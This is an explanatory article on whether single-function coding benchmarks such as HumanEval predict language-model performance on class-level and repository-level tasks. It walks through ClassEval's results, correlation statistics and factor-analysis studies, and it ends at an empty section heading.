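# How well do single-function coding tests predict what language models can do on larger software tasks?

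## The two kinds of coding test, and what it means for one to predict the other

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write software. In the best-known benchmarks of the early 2020s, the model reads a short description and writes one function, typically about a dozen lines of code. Professional programmers usually write groups of functions that depend on each other or change existing projects with thousands of files, and they sometimes build whole programs. Newer benchmarks imitate this larger work, but they take more effort to build and run, and the single-function tests remain in wide use. It therefore matters whether scores on those tests help predict how well models do on larger tasks.

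### Functions, classes and repositories

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. A function that adds up a list of prices needs only the list, but other jobs need code that keeps track of things from one call to the next. *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a vending machine as its example. In code, the machine is a class, which bundles shared data (here the stock and the customer's balance) with the functions that read and change it. These functions are called methods. One method accepts a coin, another sells an item, and another refills a slot.

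These methods depend on each other. To sell a Coke for 1.25, the purchase method has to check the balance recorded by the coin method, subtract the price and lower the stock by one. Otherwise, the display method will show the wrong number. If the coin method stores cents and the purchase method reads them as dollars, each may look fine alone, but the machine won't work. A repository, the next level up, holds a whole project, including all its code files (the vending machine might be one), tests, settings and documentation.

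Benchmarks of all these sizes mostly check answers with unit tests, which are short pieces of code that run the model's code on known inputs and compare the outcome with the right answer. One test for the vending machine stocks ten Cokes at 1.25, sets the balance to 1.25, calls the purchase method, and checks that the balance is now zero and nine Cokes remain. Du and colleagues call this a method-level test, because it calls only one method. Their class-level test uses several methods of the same machine in sequence, inserting a coin, buying a Coke, restocking ten, and then checking that the display shows 19. A class counts as correct only if it passes every test of both kinds. The tests check what the code does and not how it is written, so an unusual solution can pass as easily as the textbook one. Code can also pass with a mistake that nobody thought to test for.

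### HumanEval and MBPP

The two standard single-function benchmarks both date from 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. HumanEval has 164 Python tasks. The researchers wrote them by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, the main code-sharing site, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. In each task, the model sees the function's name and inputs and a short description, often with an example or two, and writes the rest. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per task, then check whether the answer is correct. The reference solutions average 11.5 lines.

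One of the tasks is to add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list of whole numbers, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2. The largest Codex model got this right on about 17% of its attempts. Its success rate on these short functions varied widely, from 90% for adding one to every number in a list to about 0.5% for undoing a scrambling of letters in groups of three. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of tasks at the first attempt. Later models score much higher, and the survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Huynh and Lin, 2025) reports 92.4% for OpenAI's o1. That is close to the point where the test can no longer separate strong models.

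*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Google's MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 tasks, which an entry-level programmer could solve. Each description is usually a single sentence, such as a request for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and the model is also given the three tests that its function must pass. Half the solutions are five lines or shorter. Some of the original descriptions were vague, so the researchers rewrote and checked a subset by hand. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, the same model's score rose from 63% to 79% with the clearer wording, which shows that badly written descriptions can distort scores a lot even on tasks this small.

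The functions in both benchmarks depend less on other code than those in ordinary software do. Du and colleagues count every MBPP function and 157 of the 164 HumanEval functions as entirely self-contained. The remaining seven need only a library, which is ready-made code that anyone can import. According to earlier work they cite, only about 30% of methods in open-source projects are independent of the code around them.

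Testing functions in isolation is useful, though. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) points out that a standalone function avoids complications from project organisation, dependencies and build settings, so researchers can attribute a failure to the model's code writing. But larger software tasks involve these complications, which gives people grounds to doubt that the results carry over.

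### The larger formats

In a class-level task, the model receives a skeleton that names and describes a class and each of its methods, and it has to write the code for all the methods. ClassEval has 100 such tasks with 412 methods in total, and about three quarters of those methods use the class's shared data or call other methods in the class. The average solution is 45.7 lines long, four times the average for HumanEval.

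The usual benchmark for repository-level tasks is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the project as it was before the fix, and returns a patch, a list of edits to the code. The patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. The projects average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the human fixes change about 33 lines in one or two files, so a model has to find the right place to edit before it can fix the issue.

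In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the issues. In September 2026 the top score on Vals AI's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), was 97.00%. These figures are not directly comparable because both the tasks and the setup changed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. In 2023 a search program picked some files for the model to read, whereas the 2026 models ran inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model explore the project and run commands.

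In the largest tasks, the model writes a whole program from scratch. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a written specification and an empty workspace, and the finished program must pass every hidden test. Across 186 tasks, 13 models scored between 11.7% and 67.7%. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the specification with a working copy of the program. The model can run it and read its documentation but cannot see its source code, and must write new code that behaves the same way.

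Under all-or-nothing scoring, a program can fail even when it is nearly finished. In *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of building software from scratch, 95 of the 121 failed submissions with complete test results still passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. HumanEval uses the same rule, but a mistake there fails only one function, not an entire program. Scores on the larger formats are low partly because a model has to get so much right at once before it receives any credit.

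### How pass@k works

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a benchmark needs a rule for counting attempts. The usual one is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all its tests. Drawing exactly k attempts per task and checking whether any of them works gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c attempts that pass, and calculate

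pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. The fraction is the chance that all k picked attempts failed, so subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one succeeded.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at the vending machine and two pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, which is the share of attempts that passed. For k = 3 there are ten ways to choose three attempts from five, and only one consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the benchmark had one other task, and all five attempts at it failed, the model's overall pass@1 would be 0.2 and its pass@3 would be 0.45.

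Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of skipping the counting and using 1 − (1 − 0.4)³, which gives 0.78 for the vending machine, produces estimates that are too low on average. They use 200 attempts per task in their own experiments.

The choice of k greatly affects the score. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. But picking out the working attempt from a hundred requires tests, which a programmer who wants a new function usually doesn't have. Pass@1 is the more common headline figure, and comparing a pass@1 score on one benchmark with a pass@100 score on another is meaningless.

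### Level, rank and gain

Suppose researchers test four models on single functions and on two class-level benchmarks, X and Y. The class-level scores are the criterion, the realistic measure that the researchers check the predictions against. The numbers below are invented. The last row shows model C again, after its developer trained it further on short functions.

| Model | Single functions (%) | Class test X (%) | Class test Y (%) |
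|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 35 | 82 |
| C | 70 | 25 | 66 |
| D | 60 | 15 | 74 |
| C, after extra training | 78 | 26 | 66 |

Level prediction means using a model's function score to predict its class score. Anyone who expects the percentages to stay the same on test X will be wrong by 45 points for all four models. Rank prediction means using the function scores to predict only the order of the models. This works perfectly for test X, because both tests rank the models in the order A, B, C, D. A buyer who picked A from its function score would have picked the right model. A large drop in scores therefore doesn't by itself show that function tests are useless as predictors, since the ranking can stay the same.

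Even level prediction is possible in this example despite the gap, because subtracting 45 from each function score gives the exact class score. But someone must first run several models on both tests to measure the gap, and the prediction will hold for the next model only if the gap stays the same.

Test Y has the opposite pattern. The average of the four models barely changes, from 75 to 73, but their ranking changes a lot. The model that is best at functions comes third on Test Y, and the worst comes second.

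Gain prediction is about whether an improvement on one test shows up on the other. After the extra training, C has gained eight points on functions but only one on test X, where the differences between models would have suggested a gain of eight. The four models still rank in the same order on both tests, so comparing only rankings would not reveal the shortfall. Models differ in many ways at once, such as size, age and training data, and any of these differences may raise both scores, whereas extra practice on short functions is a much narrower change.

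Researchers usually summarise this sort of table with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. If each model is a dot on a graph, with its function score along one axis and its class score along the other, Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no straight-line trend, and −1 means a perfect falling line. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation using each model's ranks instead of its scores, so it measures only how well the two rankings agree.

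For the four original models, both coefficients are exactly 1 on test X, despite the 45-point drop. On test Y, Spearman's is 0 and Pearson's is about 0.08. The two coefficients differ more when the models keep their order but the relative gaps between their scores change. If the scores on X had been 45, 12, 11 and 10, Spearman's coefficient would still be 1, but Pearson's would fall to about 0.80.

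Neither coefficient changes if every model's score drops by the same amount. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine*, a guide for veterinary researchers, warns of the same problem in their field. Two highly correlated measurements are not necessarily interchangeable, because Pearson's coefficient ignores the absolute difference between them. A coefficient based on only a few models can also be high by chance. Four models can finish in only 24 different orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically once in 24 tries, on average.

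Real benchmarks show both patterns. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss a study that rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by repeating the original method of collecting pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed intact. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that claims about rankings have better support there than claims about absolute scores. This was an easier case for prediction, because the task was the same and only the pictures were new.

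*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found less consistent rankings when it compared tests of common sense with other language tasks that people might use a model for. Models typically moved six or seven places between rankings, and the top three had little overlap.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a method that fills in a model's missing benchmark scores from known scores. The method ranked two models correctly 88.0% of the time when their actual scores differed by at least two points, and 92.1% of the time when they differed by at least five. However, it uses results from a range of benchmarks, which makes prediction easier than predicting repository work from HumanEval alone.

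Fewer people have studied gains. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021), an early example from outside coding, examined whether improvements in how people build systems hold from one benchmark to another. It distinguished this from earlier work, which had mostly tried finished systems on new test sets.

### Three views, and who needs the answer

Researchers hold broadly three positions on how well function tests predict performance on larger tasks. Some think the scores do not carry over. Du and colleagues, for instance, concluded that skill at writing single methods does not fully reflect skill at writing whole classes. Others think a single general ability drives both kinds of score, so a model that is strong on small tasks will tend to be strong on large ones. A third group thinks the realistic benchmarks are too flawed to show which view is right.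 OpenAI, for example, explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped using that benchmark because of growing contamination, meaning the presence of test material in the models' training data.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because scores could drop sharply from functions to classes while a general ability still kept the models in the same order, as on test X. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, define general coding capability as a hidden factor that makes models' results on diverse programming tasks rise and fall together, and argue that a handful of benchmarks is not enough to show that a model has more of this capability.

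People who choose models and people who train them need different kinds of prediction. A software team choosing between models mostly needs a test to rank them correctly for its own kind of work. JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* advises individual developers to try several models on their own daily tasks, since public benchmarks may not cover those tasks. People who train models need gains on one test to carry over to other tasks, because they use benchmark scores to decide which training methods to pursue. If the gains don't carry over, Shibaev and colleagues warn, the field may end up optimising for the test.

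Regulators and safety teams have a harder problem, because their rules often depend on what a model can do in absolute terms. OpenAI tracks and forecasts progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. A safety team can't tell from one model ranking above another whether either has reached the level at which stricter safeguards should apply.

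## The view that function scores do not carry over

The first study to argue that function scores do not carry over to classes came out in August 2023, when Du and colleagues at Fudan University released the ClassEval benchmark. Developers were then advertising new coding models by their HumanEval scores. The group reviewed 13 coding benchmarks and found none that asked for a whole class of interdependent methods, so it was unclear how well models would do on that kind of code.

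### How the researchers built ClassEval

Du and colleagues wrote all 100 classes by hand, which took about 500 person-hours. They did not copy classes from public projects because the models might already have seen that code in training. They took topics from HumanEval, MBPP and the public index of Python packages, and brainstormed others. Just over half of the classes are either management systems, such as one for booking cinema seats, or tools that put data into a particular format. They left out networking, graphical interfaces and programs that do several things at once, because such code often needs other classes or is hard to check with unit tests.

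One person wrote each class skeleton, a second checked it, and a third helped settle disagreements. The same people wrote the tests, and four other programmers wrote the reference solutions. There are about eight tests per method and 33 per class. Together they exercise 98.2% of the branches in the reference solutions, which are the paths code can take at a decision such as "if the item is out of stock". The figure for HumanEval is 83.2%, so a wrong answer is more likely to pass its tests.

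The researchers also made sure that the methods depended on each other. Of the 412 methods, 65% use the class's shared data, 26% call another method in the class, and some do both. The tests check methods both individually and together, so the study could report the share of methods and the share of whole classes that each model got right.

### The results

Du and colleagues tested 11 models from 2022 and 2023 and found published HumanEval scores for ten of them. The figures in the table are percentages. Each model had one attempt per task and used greedy decoding, always picking the most likely next piece of text.

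| Model | HumanEval functions | ClassEval methods | ClassEval classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 52.5 | 27.0 |
| WizardCoder | 59.8 | 35.5 | 11.0 |
| Instruct-StarCoder | 34.1 | 23.4 | 10.0 |
| Instruct-CodeGen | 32.3 | 25.1 | 11.1 |
| CodeGeeX | 22.9 | 21.6 | 9.0 |
| InCoder | 15.9 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| SantaCoder | 14.6 | 27.3 | 10.0 |
| Vicuna | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
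| PolyCoder | 6.1 | 14.6 | 3.0 |

The ClassEval paper concludes that models do substantially worse on classes than on standalone functions. It also concludes that skill at single methods "cannot equivalently represent" skill at classes, because some models that were far apart on HumanEval scored about the same on ClassEval. The paper ends with the stronger claim that the ranking from single methods "no longer holds" for classes, although the two GPT models still ranked highest.

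One plausible reason function scores might not carry over is that a method has to fit the way the rest of its class stores data. One of the classes stores healthy weight ranges in a list with two entries, the first for men and the second for women. GPT-3.5 wrote a method that looked for the women's range in the first entry, so the program crashed. The method's general plan was sound, but it didn't match how the class stored the ranges. Nearly all HumanEval functions stand alone, so a model can score well on that benchmark without having to fit its code to the rest of a class.

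### The fall in scores

The class scores support the view that function scores overstate how well models do on larger tasks. All ten models did worse on ClassEval's classes than on HumanEval's functions, and GPT-4 scored 48 points lower. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a class has about four methods on average and a mistake in any of them fails the whole class. But Du and colleagues pointed out that the models also did worse on ClassEval's individual methods than on HumanEval's functions, and suggested that code is harder to write when it depends on the code around it.

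They wrote that all the models did worse, but their own figures show three exceptions. SantaCoder, InCoder and PolyCoder, the three smallest of the seven models built specifically for code, did better on ClassEval's methods, and SantaCoder nearly doubled its score. Perhaps the skeleton helped, since it shows the model what data the class holds and what the other methods are called. Some of the methods are also very simple, like adding a coin to a balance. The claim that all models do worse holds in these figures only for whole classes.

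Class scores can still be predicted from function scores if the drop is regular enough. Subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't work, because GPT-4 lost 48 points and PolyCoder lost three. But taking 40% of each HumanEval score comes within about four points of the actual class score for nine of the ten models. For GPT-3.5, this rule gives 27.6%, and the model scored 27.0%. The exception is WizardCoder, for which the rule gives 24%, more than double its actual 11%.

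This evidence is weaker than it may look because the 40% comes from the same ten scores it is used to predict. The rule would have to work on other models before anyone relied on it. An error of four points is also large near the bottom of the table, where the rule gives 6% for SantaCoder, which scored 10%. Still, most of the drops in this table follow a pattern, which a reader who saw only the headline about falling scores would not expect.

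### The ranking

Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, 39 rank in the same order on HumanEval and on ClassEval's classes, five rank in the opposite order, and one ties on classes. So the statement that the ranking no longer holds is too strong, at least for the list as a whole.

In four of the five swaps, the two models also differ by only about one class in 100 or less. The largest gap is between SantaCoder, which solved ten classes, and InCoder, which solved six despite scoring slightly higher on HumanEval. But the order of these two can also change on single-function tasks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a stricter version of HumanEval, with the same 164 tasks and about 80 times as many tests, on which SantaCoder scored 12.8% and InCoder 12.2%.

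Du and colleagues' best evidence is the near-tie between WizardCoder and SantaCoder on classes. WizardCoder solved about four times as many HumanEval tasks, a lead of 45 points, but only 11 classes to SantaCoder's ten. WizardCoder still ranked higher, so a comparison of rankings alone would miss that someone who chose it for its lead on functions would get almost no advantage on classes. This failure is the part of the second conclusion most worth taking seriously.

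WizardCoder's extra training may have helped it much more with short problems like HumanEval's than with whole classes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) built WizardCoder by training an existing model, StarCoder, on about 78,000 more samples. GPT-3.5 produced these by repeatedly rewriting programming exercises to make them harder, using methods designed with practice sites like LeetCode in mind. The HumanEval score, averaged over many attempts, rose from 33.6% to 57.3%. The researchers checked the training examples against HumanEval's tasks and found little similarity, so copied answers are not the obvious explanation. But practice exercises are probably closer to HumanEval's short problems than to whole classes.

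Instruct-StarCoder is a closer match to WizardCoder than SantaCoder is, because it also starts from StarCoder and is the same size. It scored about 26 points lower than WizardCoder on HumanEval and solved one fewer class on ClassEval.

### How much a tie on 100 tasks can show

One class in 100 is a very small difference. If the 100 classes are like a random draw from all the classes that the researchers might have written, the usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n tasks is

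standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 11% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 100), or about 3.1 percentage points. WizardCoder could easily have scored 8% or 14% on a different 100 classes of the same kind. A rough 95% range for its underlying success rate is 5% to 17%.

The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. For scores of 11% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points if the two errors are independent. WizardCoder could then plausibly be as many as nine points ahead of SantaCoder or as many as seven points behind. The range is probably narrower because both models attempted the same classes, but calculating how much narrower requires the results for each class. The data therefore can't show that the two models are equally good at writing classes.

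Chance does not fully explain Du and colleagues' results, however. Even a nine-point lead would be far smaller than the 45-point lead on HumanEval. And if WizardCoder's underlying success rate on classes had been 24%, the figure the 40% rule gives for its function score, it would have scored 11% or lower well under one time in a hundred.

The tie also depends on giving each model only one attempt. Du and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model tried each class five times, with some randomness in its answers. WizardCoder solved 23 of the classes at least once and SantaCoder solved ten, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Single attempts in this experiment succeeded on average 12.2% of the time for WizardCoder and 8.6% for SantaCoder, so extra attempts helped WizardCoder a lot but SantaCoder hardly at all. It seems that WizardCoder could write many classes that SantaCoder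 couldn't, but not reliably. The two models were therefore close for someone who uses the first answer, but WizardCoder was better for someone who has good tests and can retry, as its higher HumanEval score had suggested.

### Problems with the comparison

Du and colleagues took the scores in the HumanEval column from Luo and colleagues' work, so the prompts and settings may differ from those in the ClassEval experiments. At least one score may belong to a different model. The 34.1% listed for Instruct-StarCoder is the same score that *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* reports for the original StarCoder, before any instruction training.

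Published HumanEval scores for the same model can also differ a lot. Luo and colleagues list GPT-4 at 67.0%, from OpenAI's own report, but it scored 88.4% in later tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) includes a table of such inconsistencies and lists SantaCoder at 18%, not 14.6%. A class score predicted from a function score therefore depends on which source is used. The WizardCoder comparison still holds, because SantaCoder's published HumanEval scores are all far below WizardCoder's.

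A more serious problem is that the models did not all write their classes in the same way. Du and colleagues tried three methods:

- the model writes the whole class at once;
- the model writes one method at a time and sees the methods it has already written;
- the model writes each method separately, without seeing the code of the others.

The last column of the table gives each model's best class score from three ways of generating the class. Writing everything at once worked best for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, while the other models did better one method at a time. With five attempts, SantaCoder solved seven more classes by building on its earlier methods than by writing the whole class at once, a large difference for a model that never solved more than about ten. Picking the best of three results also raises every score a little. This is fair if the aim is to show what each model can do at its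 best, but it means the column mixes different tasks. FudanSELab's *ClassEval Leaderboard* uses whole-class generation by default, which makes its rankings easier to interpret.

The remaining limits are less likely to change the result. All models had a window of 2,048 tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write), the most the weakest model could handle. The average class should fit comfortably, though the longest ones may have barely fit. Instruct-CodeGen's score of 11.1% is odd, because one attempt at each of 100 classes can only give a whole-number percentage. Eleven out of 99 would give 11.1%, so perhaps one task is missing. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) objects that 100 invented classes are too few and too artificial to show much about real projects.

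ClassEval also contains mistakes. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, found descriptions that omitted necessary details, skeletons that didn't match the reference solutions, and tests whose results could change from run to run. They repaired the benchmark and ran eight newer models on both versions. When models wrote the whole class at once, the repairs raised their scores by eight points on average.

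Nearly half of the total gain comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 25% to 57% and from last place to first. The other seven models gained fewer than five points on average. Gemini's success rate on individual methods also rose, from 31% to 81%, so its low score on the old version was not mainly due to difficulty making methods work together. Du and colleagues' ten models may not have been affected in the same way. But Gemini's result shows that a model can rank badly on a class-level benchmark for reasons that have little to do with writing classes, and that a ranking that disagrees with HumanEval's is not necessarily more accurate.

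### Who has repeated the claim

Much of the later work cites Du and colleagues' finding without testing it again. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *A Large-scale Class-level Benchmark Dataset for Code Generation with LLMs*, state as background that models do significantly worse on classes than on functions. They had GPT-4 write 100 classes taken from real projects and measured how closely its code resembled the human versions. They didn't run tests on the code or compare it with single functions, so their results can't confirm or contradict the claim. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) says ClassEval was created because of the limits of function tests, then studies how teams of AI agents write classes.

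The 2026 studies of classes also mostly address other questions. Liang and colleagues compared ways of generating a class. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) introduces a harder successor to ClassEval, with methods that typically depend on each other in three layers instead of the usual one or two in the original. Neither study shows whether a model's function score would have predicted its class score.

*CodeEval* (2026) tested 15 models on both function and class problems from the same benchmark, so its comparison doesn't rely on scores borrowed from elsewhere. Most models scored 5 to 10 points lower on classes, which supports the claim that scores fall, but the drop is far smaller than in ClassEval. GPT-4.1 had the highest class score, 89.0%, and its function score of 91.4% was close to the highest, so among the top models a function score would have been a good guide to class performance.

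Command-R-08-2024 reversed the pattern, scoring 47.5% on functions and 65.9% on classes. If all 15 models took both parts, the gap was even larger for the model with the lowest function score, 3.3%, because no model scored below 50.2% on classes. A model that can write half of the classes should be able to write more than one function in 30, so a technical problem such as badly formatted answers seems more likely than a real difference in skill.

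The drop may be small for most models because newer models handle classes better than those of 2023 did. *CodeEval*'s classes may also be easier, since the benchmark is designed around teaching programming concepts. Running the same models on both benchmarks would help separate the two explanations.

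## The view that one general ability drives both kinds of score

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came first and second on both HumanEval's functions and ClassEval's classes. Researchers who think one general ability drives both kinds of score expect models to usually rank in the same order on both, even when scores fall sharply on larger tasks. If they are right, single-function tests, which cost less to run, could show which models are better at larger tasks.

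Using HumanEval in place of SWE-bench Verified would save a lot of money. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.004 per task on HumanEval and $1.19 per task on SWE-bench Verified. At those prices, the full benchmarks cost about $0.66 and $595.

### The correlation in ClassEval

Du and colleagues compared models' function and class scores but did not report a correlation, though their figures are enough to calculate one. The first step in calculating Pearson's coefficient is to find how far each model scored above or below the average on each test. The ten models average 35.2% on HumanEval and 12.6% on ClassEval's classes.

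| Model | Functions, points from average | Classes, points from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +50.2 | +24.4 | 1,225 |
| GPT-3.5 | +33.7 | +14.4 | 486 |
| WizardCoder | +24.6 | −1.6 | −40 |
| Instruct-StarCoder | −1.1 | −2.6 | 3 |
| Instruct-CodeGen | −2.9 | −1.5 | 4 |
| CodeGeeX | −12.3 | −3.6 | 44 |
| InCoder | −19.3 | −6.6 | 127 |
| SantaCoder | −20.6 | −2.6 | 54 |
| Vicuna | −23.6 | −10.6 | 250 |
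| PolyCoder | −29.1 | −9.6 | 279 |

A model that is above average on both tests, or below average on both, has a positive product and raises the correlation. Only WizardCoder lowers it. Before rounding, the products add up to 2,433. The squares of the function column add up to 6,622 and those of the class column to 1,082, and dividing by the square root of their product puts the result on the scale from −1 to 1:

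r = 2,433 / √(6,622 × 1,082) = 0.91

Spearman's coefficient uses the difference between each model's two ranks. SantaCoder has the largest, because it came eighth on functions but tied for fifth place on classes, which counts as rank 5.5. The squared differences for all ten models add up to 17.5, which gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 17.5) / (10 × (10² − 1)) = 0.89

The tie calls for a small correction that doesn't change the second decimal.

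Both coefficients are high, so these data support the general-ability view better than ClassEval's conclusions would suggest. The coefficients are also uncertain. If the ten models were a random sample of all models, a standard 95% range for Pearson's coefficient would run from about 0.65 to 0.98. The result also depends heavily on the two GPT models, since GPT-4 alone accounts for half of the 2,433 and the two together account for 70%.

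### What happens without the GPT models

Among the other eight models, Pearson's coefficient falls to 0.72 and Spearman's to 0.79. Part of this fall would happen even if function scores predicted class scores equally well for weaker models.

This follows from the formula for Spearman's coefficient. Each GPT model had the same rank on both tests, so leaving these models out keeps the sum of squared rank differences at 17.5. But with fewer models, the denominator falls from 990 to 504, so the same disagreement counts almost twice as much.

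Statisticians call this range restriction: a correlation weakens when the comparison covers only subjects of similar strength. Both tests still contain as much noise as before, but there are smaller real differences for them to detect. If the relationship between the tests stays the same while the spread of function scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation should be

r_new = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

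Removing the GPT models reduces the standard deviation of the function scores, a measure of their spread, from 27.1 points to 17.2, so u is 0.64. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.81, but the actual correlation is 0.72, so range restriction explains only about half of the drop in correlation.

WizardCoder accounts for most of the rest. Leaving it out as well raises the correlation among the remaining seven models to 0.80, even though this narrows the range further. But WizardCoder's weak class score comes from a single attempt at each class, and the same calculation gives quite a different result when it uses Du and colleagues' five-attempt experiment.

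| Class score | Pearson, all ten models | Pearson, without the GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, always the likeliest text | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Average success rate over five attempts | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| At least one success in five attempts | 0.98 | 0.97 |

HumanEval scores predicted almost perfectly how many classes a model could solve at least once in five attempts, even among the eight weaker models. They predicted the success rate of single attempts less well. Eight models is a very small sample, and the first two rows are more relevant to someone who can't test several answers and keep the best one. But the fall to 0.72 is not good evidence that function tests stop being predictive among weaker models.

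### One factor behind many benchmarks

A correlation between two tests could come from a general ability or from a narrower skill that both tests require. Researchers therefore apply factor analysis to many tests. They look for hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why models' scores rise and fall together, and measure how much of the variation each factor accounts for. When there is a single factor, a test's correlation with it is called the test's loading.

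Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and a comparison with random data gave no support for a second one. All ten benchmarks loaded highly on this factor, including three that involve coding or command-line work.

The table lists six of them. If the factor alone links the tests, the correlation between any two should be roughly the product of their loadings. The last column shows each test's correlation with Terminal-Bench, estimated by this rule. In Terminal-Bench, models carry out realistic tasks by typing commands into a computer.

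| Benchmark | What it asks for | Loading | Implied correlation with Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science answers | 0.943 | 0.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solutions to programming-contest problems | 0.926 | 0.77 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 0.922 | 0.77 |
| Terminal-Bench | Realistic command-line work | 0.834 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice answers in many subjects | 0.825 | 0.69 |
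| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic answers | 0.768 | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.77 is useful but far from perfect. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model with the higher LiveCodeBench score will also score higher on Terminal-Bench in about 78% of randomly chosen pairs. The figure will be lower for models of similar strength, which are the ones buyers usually choose between.

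In this table, the science questions predict realistic computer work at least as well as the programming problems do. This is consistent with a general ability driving the scores, but it also means that a coding test has no special value for predicting such work. The study did not include HumanEval or SWE-bench among its ten benchmarks, so it gives no direct figure for them.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies methods from research on human intelligence to benchmark scores, including scores on HumanEval. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for tests of human mental ability. HumanEval was the only coding test of the five, and the others covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. The result therefore shows that models good at writing short functions also tended to be good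 at school mathematics and exam questions, but not whether they were good at working in repositories.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings often agreed about as well between tests of different capabilities as between tests of the same capability, except for summarisation. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, the rankings from two reasoning tests should agree more closely than those from a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

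They also predicted models' answers to individual questions, using either one ability per benchmark or one ability shared by two benchmarks. Using separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning barely improved the predictions. This supports the idea of a general ability. But coding was not one of the four capabilities in the study, and the researchers left out all tasks that took more than one exchange with the model, so extending the result to repository work is a guess.

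They also found, across tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, that the way a benchmark was scored predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than the concept it was supposed to measure. HumanEval and ClassEval both ask for Python code in reply to a written description and check it with unit tests, so some of the high correlation between them may come from this shared format. If so, HumanEval would be a worse predictor for tasks where the model has to explore a project and run commands.

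### A possible counterexample within coding

*CoCo-Bench* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on several kinds of coding work. Models that were good at predicting what a piece of code would output were also good at writing code, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But scores for writing code and scores for modifying it had a correlation of only 0.36. The modification tasks asked models to repair code after an error message or update it for a changed library, which is closer to everyday maintenance than writing a new function is.

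If this low figure is right, there is more than one coding ability, and HumanEval may not measure the one that matters for fixing bugs. However, nearly all the modification scores are multiples of 5%, so there were probably only about 20 tasks, and solving one more or one fewer could move a model several places. The result also depends heavily on the model listed as ChatGPT4, which had the third-best score for writing code but tied for last at modifying it, with 15%. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.53, which is still well below 0.94, but a larger set of tasks would be needed to show that writing and modifying code are separate skills.

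### What a general factor explains

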